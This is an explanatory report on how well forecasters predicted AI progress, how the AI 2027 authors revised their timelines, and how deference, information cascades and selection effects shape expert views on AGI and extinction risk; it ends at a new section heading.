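AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, found the 421 respondents to its 2025 survey mainly through X and its own newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

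Around the start of 2025, a group of forecasters predicted the state of AI at the end of that year. The research group Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to score the forecasts.

| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
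| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI calls the benchmark forecasts mostly right, though a late correction that raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% slightly weakens that assessment. Of the five median forecasts, two were nearly exact, two were much too low and one was too high.

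Respondents underestimated revenue more than anything else. The $4.7 billion starting figure was several months old, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents also underestimated how useful models would become to someone trying to make a weapon. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

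About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, so these respondents judged their own uncertainty fairly well. For revenue, 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The later group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but if the two groups were equally accurate, a difference at least that large would still turn up by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

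The survey contained hardly any sceptics, so it does not show that sceptics forecast as well as believers. Of the respondents, 90% expected human-level machines in 2040 or earlier, so most of the "later" group expected them in the 2030s. Epoch AI also notes that a person can have long timelines and still expect high benchmark scores. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. He disagrees with Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, mainly about how well benchmark scores indicate an AI's ability to do real work.

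### Todd's ranking

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI researchers had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

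Todd has a stake in this result. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. His finding that nearly everyone expected slower progress than occurred supports his side of that argument. He was also on LEAP, the panel whose members he ranked, and he chose which questions to compare.

He still judges his own record harshly. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents, who made their forecasts about half a year before him, got the 2025 figure almost exactly right. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. His estimate of six hours for METR's 80% time horizon looks about right, while most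 panellists had said three. He may have overestimated revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion a year for the leading companies by the end of 2026. Superforecasters expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two had passed that by July.

Todd's explanation for his misses probably applies to other forecasters. AI progress sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster trend would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, even though the score had doubled and could double again. Both errors are natural for a cautious person, and they make forecasts too low when progress is exponential.

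The biggest miss was in mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted this kind of progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

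Marcus has stronger evidence against the company leaders. Marcus (2026), *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, recalls that in April 2024 Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. That didn't happen. In August 2026 Musk forecast that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus considers this the same forecast with a later date. He says he offered to bet a million dollars each time and got no answer.

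Todd's rule of thumb is also generous to the leaders, because an event promised in six months that arrives after 18 has taken three times as long. The deadlines for the leaders' boldest forecasts haven't passed, since Amodei's is the end of 2027 and Altman's is January 2029. So far they have a good record on the direction and approximate speed of progress, but their forecasts of AGI can't be judged yet.

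The cautious forecasters have been right about the wider economy. Todd and most of the others expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

### *AI 2027* and its authors' revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate its own development. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year (the mode), but their medians were somewhat later. Many readers mistook 2027 for their expected date.

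In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had coding automation arriving 21 months after publication. At the slower pace, it would arrive after about 32 months (21 divided by 0.65), in late 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate to about 75%, which would bring these dates forward to roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028.

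The 65% comes from grouping predictions by topic before averaging. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though the authors consider this a worse guide. Coding time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown in the original graph, but that graph contained an error. Compared with the corrected curve, which rises more slowly, they grew at 104% of the predicted pace. Software benchmarks were well behind, with a best score of 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, when the scenario predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion compared with a predicted $18 billion.

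Meanwhile, the authors kept revising their forecasts. The table gives their median dates for the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

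In November 2026 the group made a much larger change to its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, because the company must prefer an all-AI staff to the best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

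Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) describes in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said its guess was that AI itself now accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. It concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of the report leaves out the evidence for this.

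Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is currently speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, where 0.9 is the extra speed and 0.8 is the share of it due to AI. If AI accounted for only half of the extra speed, the factor would be 1.45, and with METR's lowest estimate of the acceleration it would be less than 1.1. At 1.7, reality would be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

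### Good updating or a weak method?

The AI Futures Project has moved its date four times in 19 months, once later and then three times earlier. A forecaster who never revised while AI changed this quickly would be ignoring the evidence, but an outsider shouldn't be able to predict which way the revisions will go. As Alice's case showed, someone who knows which way she will move should move now. A group that only ever postponed its date would fail this test. The project's three moves earlier are only weak evidence that its revisions were predictable, because even if each direction were equally likely, three revisions in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time.

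There is also a limit on how much a good forecaster should change her estimates. Suppose she starts at 20% on a yes-or-no question, squares every change she makes, including the final one to 0% or 100% when the answer is known, and adds up the squares. Over many such questions, the sum should average 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. A forecaster who goes from 20% to 60%, back to 20% and up to 60% again has reached three times that figure with the question still open. Forecasters who often do this are reacting to noise.

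Four revisions are too few for such a calculation, so the reasons for each one are a better guide. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several for the April revision. METR had improved its measurements and new models had continued the fast trend, so the forecasters shortened their estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. That was an ordinary response to data, but Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. No measurement determines the required time horizon, and in August the forecasters conceded that it was unclear which one, if any, corresponds to full automation.

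In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2. He assumed that the gain above 1 doubles every five months until uplift reaches 20, when AI could replace the programmers. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the resulting date is May 2028.

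The weak point is the starting value for uplift. Anthropic's staff estimated about 4, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its own figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 4 brings the date forward to September 2027, and starting from 1.2 pushes it back to May 2029.

In August the authors felt somewhat more confident, partly because uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. But they had fed all three into the same model, so the agreement couldn't reveal a mistake in how that model calculates the effect of automation on the speed of further progress. METR's report gave reason to doubt that calculation. Even the authors' most aggressive forecast in August gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November.

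The revisions show that the forecasters are honest but their method is fragile. They publish dates, grade themselves, admit errors and change their minds in both directions, which is more than most people in this debate do. But in August Lifland thought there was only a 10% chance of even the coding milestone by June 2027, and by November he thought the harder one was likely within that year. A single report that relies on a guess shouldn't change a forecast that much unless the earlier forecast was poorly supported. Mowshowitz gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under a 50% chance. He thinks many people were making up for not updating months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were moving.

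### From capabilities to extinction

People who worry about AI sometimes argue that the sceptics underestimated its abilities and have therefore probably underestimated its dangers. The record on abilities does favour the experts over the superforecasters. On the XPT's four AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 that the experts had the better picture of AI progress. But one general surge in AI would raise all four results, so the real odds are much lower, though the results are still some evidence in the experts' favour.

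The argument depends on an unstated premise, that whatever made someone right about AI's abilities also makes them right about what very capable systems will do and whether people can control them. A forecaster could predict every benchmark result by extending a line on a graph and still know nothing about either question.

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were already 90% sure that AI would outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100. If they became certain of it, and nothing else in their view changed, their median risk estimate would rise from 0.12% to about 0.13%. If they also expected it sooner, the increase should be somewhat larger, because there would be more years for something to go wrong, but their estimate would still be far below 20%.

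Avital Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute after the XPT, argued that people who feared extinction and people who didn't had expected the same results on many short-run questions, so the outcomes on those questions can't show which group is right about 2100. Their short-run forecasts differed mostly on how fast AI would improve.

One of the sceptics' reasons for doubting a catastrophe was that the world usually changes slowly, but AI has since improved faster than they expected. Anyone whose low estimate of the risk rests mainly on that reason should raise the estimate. The FrontierMath results have little bearing on the estimates of sceptics who rely instead on the difficulty of killing everyone, or on people's ability to keep control.

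The concerned group's mistakes about timing are likewise weak evidence against its views on risk. If superintelligence does not arrive in 2027, that will count against the AI Futures Project's timelines, but hardly against its view that such a system would be dangerous.

General forecasting skill does not fill the gap either. In *ForecastBench* (2024), expert human forecasters beat the best language model at predicting future events. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November 2026, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Nobody yet knows how quickly the skill of either AI or human forecasters fades on unfamiliar kinds of question.

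The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will help show whose timeline forecasts are more accurate. Testing forecasts about danger would require near-term questions about how AI systems behave and how well people control them, and the two sides would have to give clearly different answers. The tournament produced few such questions.

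## Relying on the judgement of a few people

Track records can't yet show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust, and few people have time to work through the arguments themselves, so most take at least part of their view from someone else. *Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) defines deferring as adopting someone else's view on a question over one's own, or instead of taking the time to form one. Deferring is often sensible, but it makes it hard to tell how many of the hundreds of people with an opinion on a question have examined it themselves.

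### Deference, persuasion and conformity

A student who thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2035 could have come to that view in several ways. She may be deferring to a researcher she respects, or she may have read the researcher's argument and been persuaded by it. She may take whatever date a forecasting site shows because she trusts the way the site combines forecasts. Or she may be conforming, because everyone at her office says 2035 and she wants to fit in.

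We could tell why a student believed the forecast from what changes her mind. A student who deferred to the researcher will follow if the researcher moves the forecast to 2045 without explaining why, and if someone finds a flaw in the argument, she will wait to hear what the researcher thinks. A student who agreed with the argument will reconsider because of the flaw, but not because of the unexplained change. One who trusts the forecasting site will change her forecast only when the site does, and one who conformed to the people around her may change hers when she changes jobs.

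*Epistemic deference*, a short note on the subject, points out that people can defer without being modest. A modest person averages the views of those around her, but a deferential person can pick a single person to follow, and so can hold a very unusual view entirely on trust.

People can find it hard to tell which of these they are doing. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) describes a listener who is told that AGI is some number of years away and is given technical reasons. She thinks the reasons changed her mind, but she mostly trusted the speaker. She has also heard only the reasons the speaker chose to give, and may never hear the counterarguments.

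An employee can carry out a plan without agreeing with it, which Cotton-Barratt calls deferring to authority. But if an organisation plans on the assumption that AGI will arrive by 2030, staff who work on that assumption may come to believe it. Junior staff also have an incentive to present the boss's view as their own conclusion, because senior people tend to see independent agreement as a sign of good judgement.

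### Counting the same evidence twice

An independent impression is what a person would believe based on the evidence and arguments alone. Her all-things-considered belief also takes account of what other people think. She should usually act on her all-things-considered belief, but if she reports only that, her listeners can easily count someone else's opinion twice.

For example, suppose Maria's independent impression is that AGI will arrive in 2060. An expert says 2035, and Maria gives the expert 80% of the weight, so she tells people 2040. Tom asks both of them, averages their answers and gets 2037.5. He thinks he has weighted two people equally, but his date is 90% the expert's and 10% Maria's, because the expert supplied half of his average directly and another 40% through Maria. If Maria had told him 2060, his average would have been 2047.5. Tom will also be too confident, because his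 sources seem to be five years apart when their independent impressions differ by 25.

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* raises the possibility that everyone's knowledge of timelines comes from "the same (e.g.) ten people". It suggests that people who haven't formed their own view should say whom they are following, and that anyone who asks someone for their timeline should also ask how they arrived at it.

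Another commenter on the post tried this in 2018, when more than a dozen people said they had heard from smart people they trusted that AI would soon reach a certain level of ability. The commenter talked to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The dozen or more opinions were largely one opinion repeated. The prediction was correct, and AI reached that level about a year later. Deference can spread true beliefs as well as false ones, so the number of people repeating a belief doesn't help show whether it is true.

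### Whom people follow on timelines

*Deference on AI timelines* reports an October 2022 survey of users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites where people discuss AI risk at length. Anyone could take part, and 91 people did. They named the three people or sources they deferred to most on timelines, in order.

Respondents most often named themselves, meaning their own independent impressions, and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Cotra had written a report for Open Philanthropy that forecast when advanced AI would arrive by comparing the computing power used to train AI with estimates from biology, such as the computation done by a human brain. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named about twice as often as anyone further down the list. When the organisers gave three points for a first choice,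 two for a second and one for a third, the order changed slightly but the overall results were similar.

Even these names overstate the variety of views, because some of the people rely on similar assumptions. *Deference on AI timelines* groups Cotra, her report, Karnofsky and Christiano into one cluster around Open Philanthropy, places Yudkowsky and his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in another, and gives Kokotajlo his own. Other groupings would also be reasonable. A reader suspected that some of the less popular choices also deferred to people in these clusters, which would mean there were even fewer independent sources.

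The survey can't show how common deference is. The respondents chose to take part, and people who had formed their own view may have been keener to. Some may also have claimed an independent impression because it sounds better, even to themselves. The organisers didn't define how much thinking makes a view independent or ask how much weight people gave to each choice. The results date from the month before ChatGPT came out, so the names could well be different now.

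Respondents seldom named Metaculus or Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers. When Epoch AI weighted forecasts itself, it had given more weight to Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, and less to Cotra. These forum users mostly relied on individuals whose reasoning they could read, rather than on methods for combining many people's forecasts.

A few people seem to influence estimates of extinction risk too. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant would have cut their estimate sharply if a few named alignment researchers had halved theirs.

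### When fifty opinions are worth two

A standard formula shows how much information is lost when people's errors are related. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ (rho). The variance of their average is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the errors were independent, the average of m estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be just as accurate:

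m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 50 people and a correlation of 0.5, m is 50 / 25.5, or about 2. Adding more people hardly helps, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors | 50 people are worth | 1,000 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration. The important question is whether people make the same errors, which is hard to measure before the outcome is known, since people also agree when they are all right. Errors about AI do seem to be correlated, since the XPT's experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, even though they worked in separate teams for part of the time.

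Copying also distorts an average by giving too much weight to popular sources. Suppose 30 of 50 people repeat one expert's date, ten repeat another's, and the last ten work out their own. The group then has 12 independent estimates. If all 12 are equally good, averaging the 50 answers is only about as accurate as averaging 2.5 independent estimates, because the first expert gets 60% of the weight. Someone who knew who had copied whom could count each of the 12 estimates once and get a more accurate average, so it helps when people say whom they are following.

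### Information cascades

In the examples so far, each person's thinking adds something, but when people give their opinions one after another, later people's thinking can add nothing. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) showed that this can happen even if everyone is rational and nobody cares about fitting in.

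*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains the model with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol. In this report's version, they say in turn whether AGI will arrive by 2040, with yes and no equally likely at the start. Each has done private research that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and each hears the earlier answers but not the research behind them.

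1. Ann has nobody to follow, so she gives the answer her research suggests. Suppose she says yes.
2. Bob can tell what Ann's research found. If his own research also says yes, he says yes. If it says no, the two findings cancel out, and he tosses a coin.
3. Carol has now heard yes twice, say. She knows that Ann's research said yes and that Bob's probably did. Even if her own says no, the chance that yes is right is still about 57%, so she says yes.
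4. Dan knows that Carol would have said yes whatever her research found, so her answer tells him nothing. He is in the same position as Carol was, and he says yes too. So does everyone after him.

From Carol onwards, the group is in an information cascade. (If Ann and Bob had disagreed, their answers would have cancelled out and Carol would have started afresh, as Ann did.) The cascade can easily be wrong. With research of accuracy p, the formulas in the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues imply that a long line of people ends up in the wrong cascade with probability:

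(2 − p)(1 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

When p is 0.7, a thousand people in a line are wrong about 25% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 30% for Ann on her own. If they had shared their research, they would almost never have been wrong.

In Banerjee's example, 100 people choose between two restaurants, A and B, and they initially think A is slightly more likely to be better. Ninety-nine of them have private information that favours B. If the only person whose information favours A chooses first, the second person's information cancels the first's, so she goes by A's slight initial advantage. This is the best choice for her, but it doesn't show the people after her that her information favoured B. They all do the same as her, and all 100 eat at A.

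Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the best-informed person speaks first, everyone else follows, so an expert can start a cascade immediately. Later speakers are better off when the first speaker is slightly less accurate than the others, because the second speaker then relies on her own information and reveals it. This is a reason for a research group discussing timelines to let its most famous member speak last.

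The debate about AI differs from the cascade model in two helpful ways. Forecasters often publish their reasons, and if everyone could see everyone else's evidence, people would eventually settle on the right answer. Forecasters also usually give a date or a probability, and a small change in that number can reveal private information that a yes-or-no answer would hide. But listeners can interpret the change only if they know how much of the number is based on other people's views, which forecasters often don't say. A strict cascade is more likely in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to sign an open letter or take a job in AI safety.

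Cascades are also easily broken by a single piece of public evidence, because they rest on the information of the first few people no matter how many join later. Social pressure, by contrast, usually gets stronger as more people join. The many revisions to timelines after METR's report in November 2026 could reflect either a fragile consensus breaking or independent forecasters reacting to the same important news, so the revisions alone can't show that there was a cascade.

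### How much weight to give Yudkowsky

The most detailed public argument about deferring to one person concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone else to develop the case that AI could cause extinction. In spring 2022 he published an essay, often called "Death with Dignity", in which he wrote as if humanity had almost no chance of survival. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thought that this was frightening people more than the evidence justified. His reply, *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

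1. Many people give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk extra weight because it is his.
2. A person's past forecasts are evidence of how far to trust the present ones.
3. Yudkowsky's record on technology is mixed at best, and he tends to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence.
4. He doesn't seem to have taken this record into account in public.
5. So his estimate should count for no more than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

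Garfinkel didn't want people to ignore Yudkowsky's arguments or to stop worrying. His own estimate of existential risk from misaligned AI this century was a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

As evidence for the first premise, Garfinkel cited the reaction to the essay, which offered hardly any new arguments. He thought the same essay by someone else would have had far less effect. A defender replied that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words on the difficulty of alignment in the preceding months, so readers did not have to rely on his word alone. The defender also thought the essay was mainly about how to think and behave when the odds are bad. Another commenter doubted that many readers had finished those earlier discussions, and added that people can read the arguments on both sides and still defer to Yudkowsky about how strong they are.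 Such deference seems the most likely explanation of the reaction, because the strength of the arguments is the hardest thing for an outsider to judge.

The third premise rests on five examples:

| Date | Yudkowsky's view | Garfinkel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and lead to extinction by default | It didn't arrive |
| 2001 | His small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It didn't |
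| 2008 | A small team with a few deep insights and little computing power could set off an explosion in AI's abilities | AI progress has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data |
| Early 2010s | The chance of doom was around 50% | The arguments had important gaps |
| 2016 | Theorems about rational choice help to show that AI is dangerous | Later analysis suggests the theorems have few implications for how AI will behave |

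Garfinkel said he had picked examples that made Yudkowsky look bad, so they can't show how often Yudkowsky is right. Only the first two are clear misses, and both come from early in Yudkowsky's career. He was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology prediction, and he has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel still thought the prediction was relevant because it was so similar to the present one and because Yudkowsky had based years of work on it. After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded he had not done enough to defend his overall conclusion and said he might drop the example about rational choice.

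Events since 2022 have not settled the 2008 dispute. AI now appears to be speeding up its own development, as Yudkowsky expected. But this is happening inside companies with vast computing power, whereas he had expected it to start with a handful of people in a basement.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to the standard itself. He thought that anyone who makes big claims in a new field will get some of them wrong, and that most people with clean records have them because they never said anything bold. He also thought that deference is most useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had an outstanding record of finding important ones. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original but thought this was a separate question from whether his probabilities were accurate. The first person to take a theory seriously may be too attached to it, and may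 have been early only because he was too easily convinced.

Ngo also saw a problem with judging people by the probabilities they state. Yudkowsky may be badly calibrated, or he may be reporting his independent impression while more cautious people report a belief already adjusted for other people's views. If readers trust only those who sound moderate, they may be deferring to people who have themselves deferred to others.

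Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that the exact probability matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to fund. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. Someone who believed that would think preventing an engineered pandemic could save humanity's future in only one case in 10,000, because AI destroys it anyway in all the others. At 50%, it could do so in half of cases, which makes the same work 5,000 times as valuable.

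But Yudkowsky's claim was unclear. A participant in the discussion guessed that his real estimate of the chance of doom was about 95%, because he used 99.99% for the chance "without miracles", meaning if none of his claims is too pessimistic. At 95%, the difference in value falls from a factor of 5,000 to a factor of ten. Anyone who had moved money because of the higher figure would have been deferring to a number that Yudkowsky may not have believed.

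Ngo proposed correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then giving his view substantial weight. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks the claims behind his research are 90% likely to be right, while Ngo thinks 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's 90% for overconfidence gives 45%. If that estimate gets 30% of the weight and Ngo's gets the rest, the result is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%. This doubles Ngo's original estimate, a difference he considered small given the other uncertainties about a grant. Shah thought this missed the point, because the two sides could disagree by factors of thousands about which projects were worth funding.

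Somebody else suggested Nate Soares as a second opinion, since he came to the field much later than Yudkowsky and holds nearly the same view for nearly the same reasons. The reply was that Soares ran MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, and probably couldn't have become its director if he had disagreed. The two may have examined the arguments separately, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be.

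Ngo and Shah agreed that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's stated probability without adjustment, and Garfinkel's argument is strong enough to support that. His argument doesn't show that Yudkowsky deserves no more weight than any other researcher, which would require a fair count of Yudkowsky's successes and failures and of everyone else's.

### The case for following others

Expecting everyone to think for themselves instead of deferring has serious drawbacks. The arguments about AI risk draw on machine learning, economics and philosophy, and hardly anyone is good at all three. A beginner who reasons about them alone will often make mistakes that others corrected years ago. Cotton-Barratt therefore recommends that people defer early in their study of an established subject, while staying curious about why the experts might be right. He also recommends deferring when the answer matters but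 the person doesn't want to master the topic.

A simple model shows how much accuracy a novice loses by relying only on their own judgement. Suppose a novice's estimate of when AGI will arrive is typically off by 20 years and an expert's by 10, and their errors are independent. The most accurate weighted average of the two gives the expert's estimate 80% of the weight and the novice's 20%, and is typically off by about nine years. Adding the novice's estimate to the expert's therefore reduces the typical error by only about one year.

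If novices' mistakes are unrelated, the average of 100 novices' estimates would typically be off by only two years, while 100 people who copied the expert would be off by ten. As in Banerjee's restaurants, each person does best by deferring, even though the group would do best if nobody did.

The advantage disappears if the novices make similar mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, their average is off by about 14 years, which is worse than the expert. They beat the expert only if the correlation is below about 0.24. People who learn about AI risk from the same few essays are unlikely to be that independent, even if they all think hard. Asking newcomers to form their own views helps the group mainly when they bring different knowledge, as an economist or a chip engineer might.

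Emrik, a commenter replying to Cotton-Barratt, suggested that someone with a big decision to make should use all the available evidence, including other people's opinions. In Emrik's view, an expert whom others follow should instead concentrate on the arguments and be reluctant to move towards colleagues' views, so that the expert's opinion stays worth having. Cotton-Barratt adds that a group is safer when it openly follows a single source, such as one report or a prediction market, because everyone can then see where the belief came from.

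*Disciplined iconoclasm* (2025) compares expert opinion to the stock market. The market is often wrong, but very few people can beat it, because they have to spot its mistakes without making bigger ones of their own. Its author thinks people in effective altruism are too quick to believe they can, and in the comments accuses them of ignoring the many AI researchers who doubt that present methods will lead to AGI. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* describes a similar tendency, "anti-deference", in which people in a group who distrust a critic such as Gary Marcus enough may become more confident of AGI when he says it is far off.

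The comparison with the stock market is less convincing for AI than for most subjects. Investors who are wrong lose money and soon find out, whereas AI researchers lose little from a bad forecast of AGI. As a group, AI researchers have recently underestimated progress. People who defer to experts will also get very different answers depending on which experts they pick, since AI safety leaders expect AGI much sooner than LEAP's experts do.

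### Who joins the field, and what they gain by speaking

People who think extinction risk is high are more likely to make it their career, so experts on it are not a random sample of the people who have considered it. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments, and 500 conclude that the risk is 1%, 300 that it is 5%, and 200 that it is 25%. Their average estimate is 7%. If 1% of the first group, 5% of the second and half of the third go into the field, it has 5 + 15 + 100, or 120, members, and their average estimate is 21.5%.

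Everyone in this example was honest and nobody changed their mind, but the field's average is three times that of the people who studied the arguments. Garfinkel mentions this effect as a reason not to simply adopt the average view of people who have thought about AI risk. Correcting for it would require finding the people who looked at the arguments and then did something else, but they rarely write about the subject.

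Selection doesn't show that the field is wrong, however. The 200 most worried people may have been the ones who understood the arguments best. Selection also affects the other groups. People who think that building AI is too dangerous are less likely to work for companies that build it, so the staff will seem calmer than the whole group of people who considered working there. Forecasting tournaments reward people for expecting slow change when the questions are about things that change little, so superforecasters may include too few people who see sudden changes coming.

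Incentives can also influence what people say. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, the computer scientist Andrew Ng says that frightening predictions attract attention. He adds that they can make a company look valuable, since a technology that could destroy the world must be powerful, and can help it persuade governments to regulate its competitors heavily. Ng also describes people who were praised for mild warnings, became more alarmist over time, and felt they had to stay consistent with the position they had taken in public.

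Ng gives no data, and he says it is hard to guess why any particular person acts as they do. He also has a side in the dispute, since he strongly favours open-source AI, which rules inspired by fear of extinction might restrict.

Companies that sell AI can also profit from reassurance, since they do better if customers and regulators think their products are safe. They may gain from telling investors that AGI is close. These interests can push their forecasts of AGI earlier and their estimates of the danger lower, though sometimes, as Ng says, talk of danger helps to sell the technology. Safety organisations find it easier to raise money if AGI seems near, so when a company and a safety group both give an early date, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Well-known sceptics have an incentive to stay sceptical, because their audience expects it.

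Incentives are a reason to check a claim more carefully, but they can't show that it is false. A change of mind is more informative. Holden Karnofsky was publicly dismissive of AI risk before he came to take it seriously, and he then wrote about why he had been wrong. Garfinkel counts this in Karnofsky's favour. Selection for early worry can't explain his view, and he had to overcome the pressure for consistency that Ng describes. It would also be informative if a safety researcher concluded that the danger was small and said so publicly.

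## When insiders warn the public

In September 2026, a researcher leaving Anthropic publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and a senior colleague who was staying agreed. Hardly any readers could check the warning themselves, so they had to decide how much to trust the two men. In polls over the following weeks, most Americans said they were worried that AI could end humanity, but few seem to have done much about it.

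### Poll answers and beliefs that guide action

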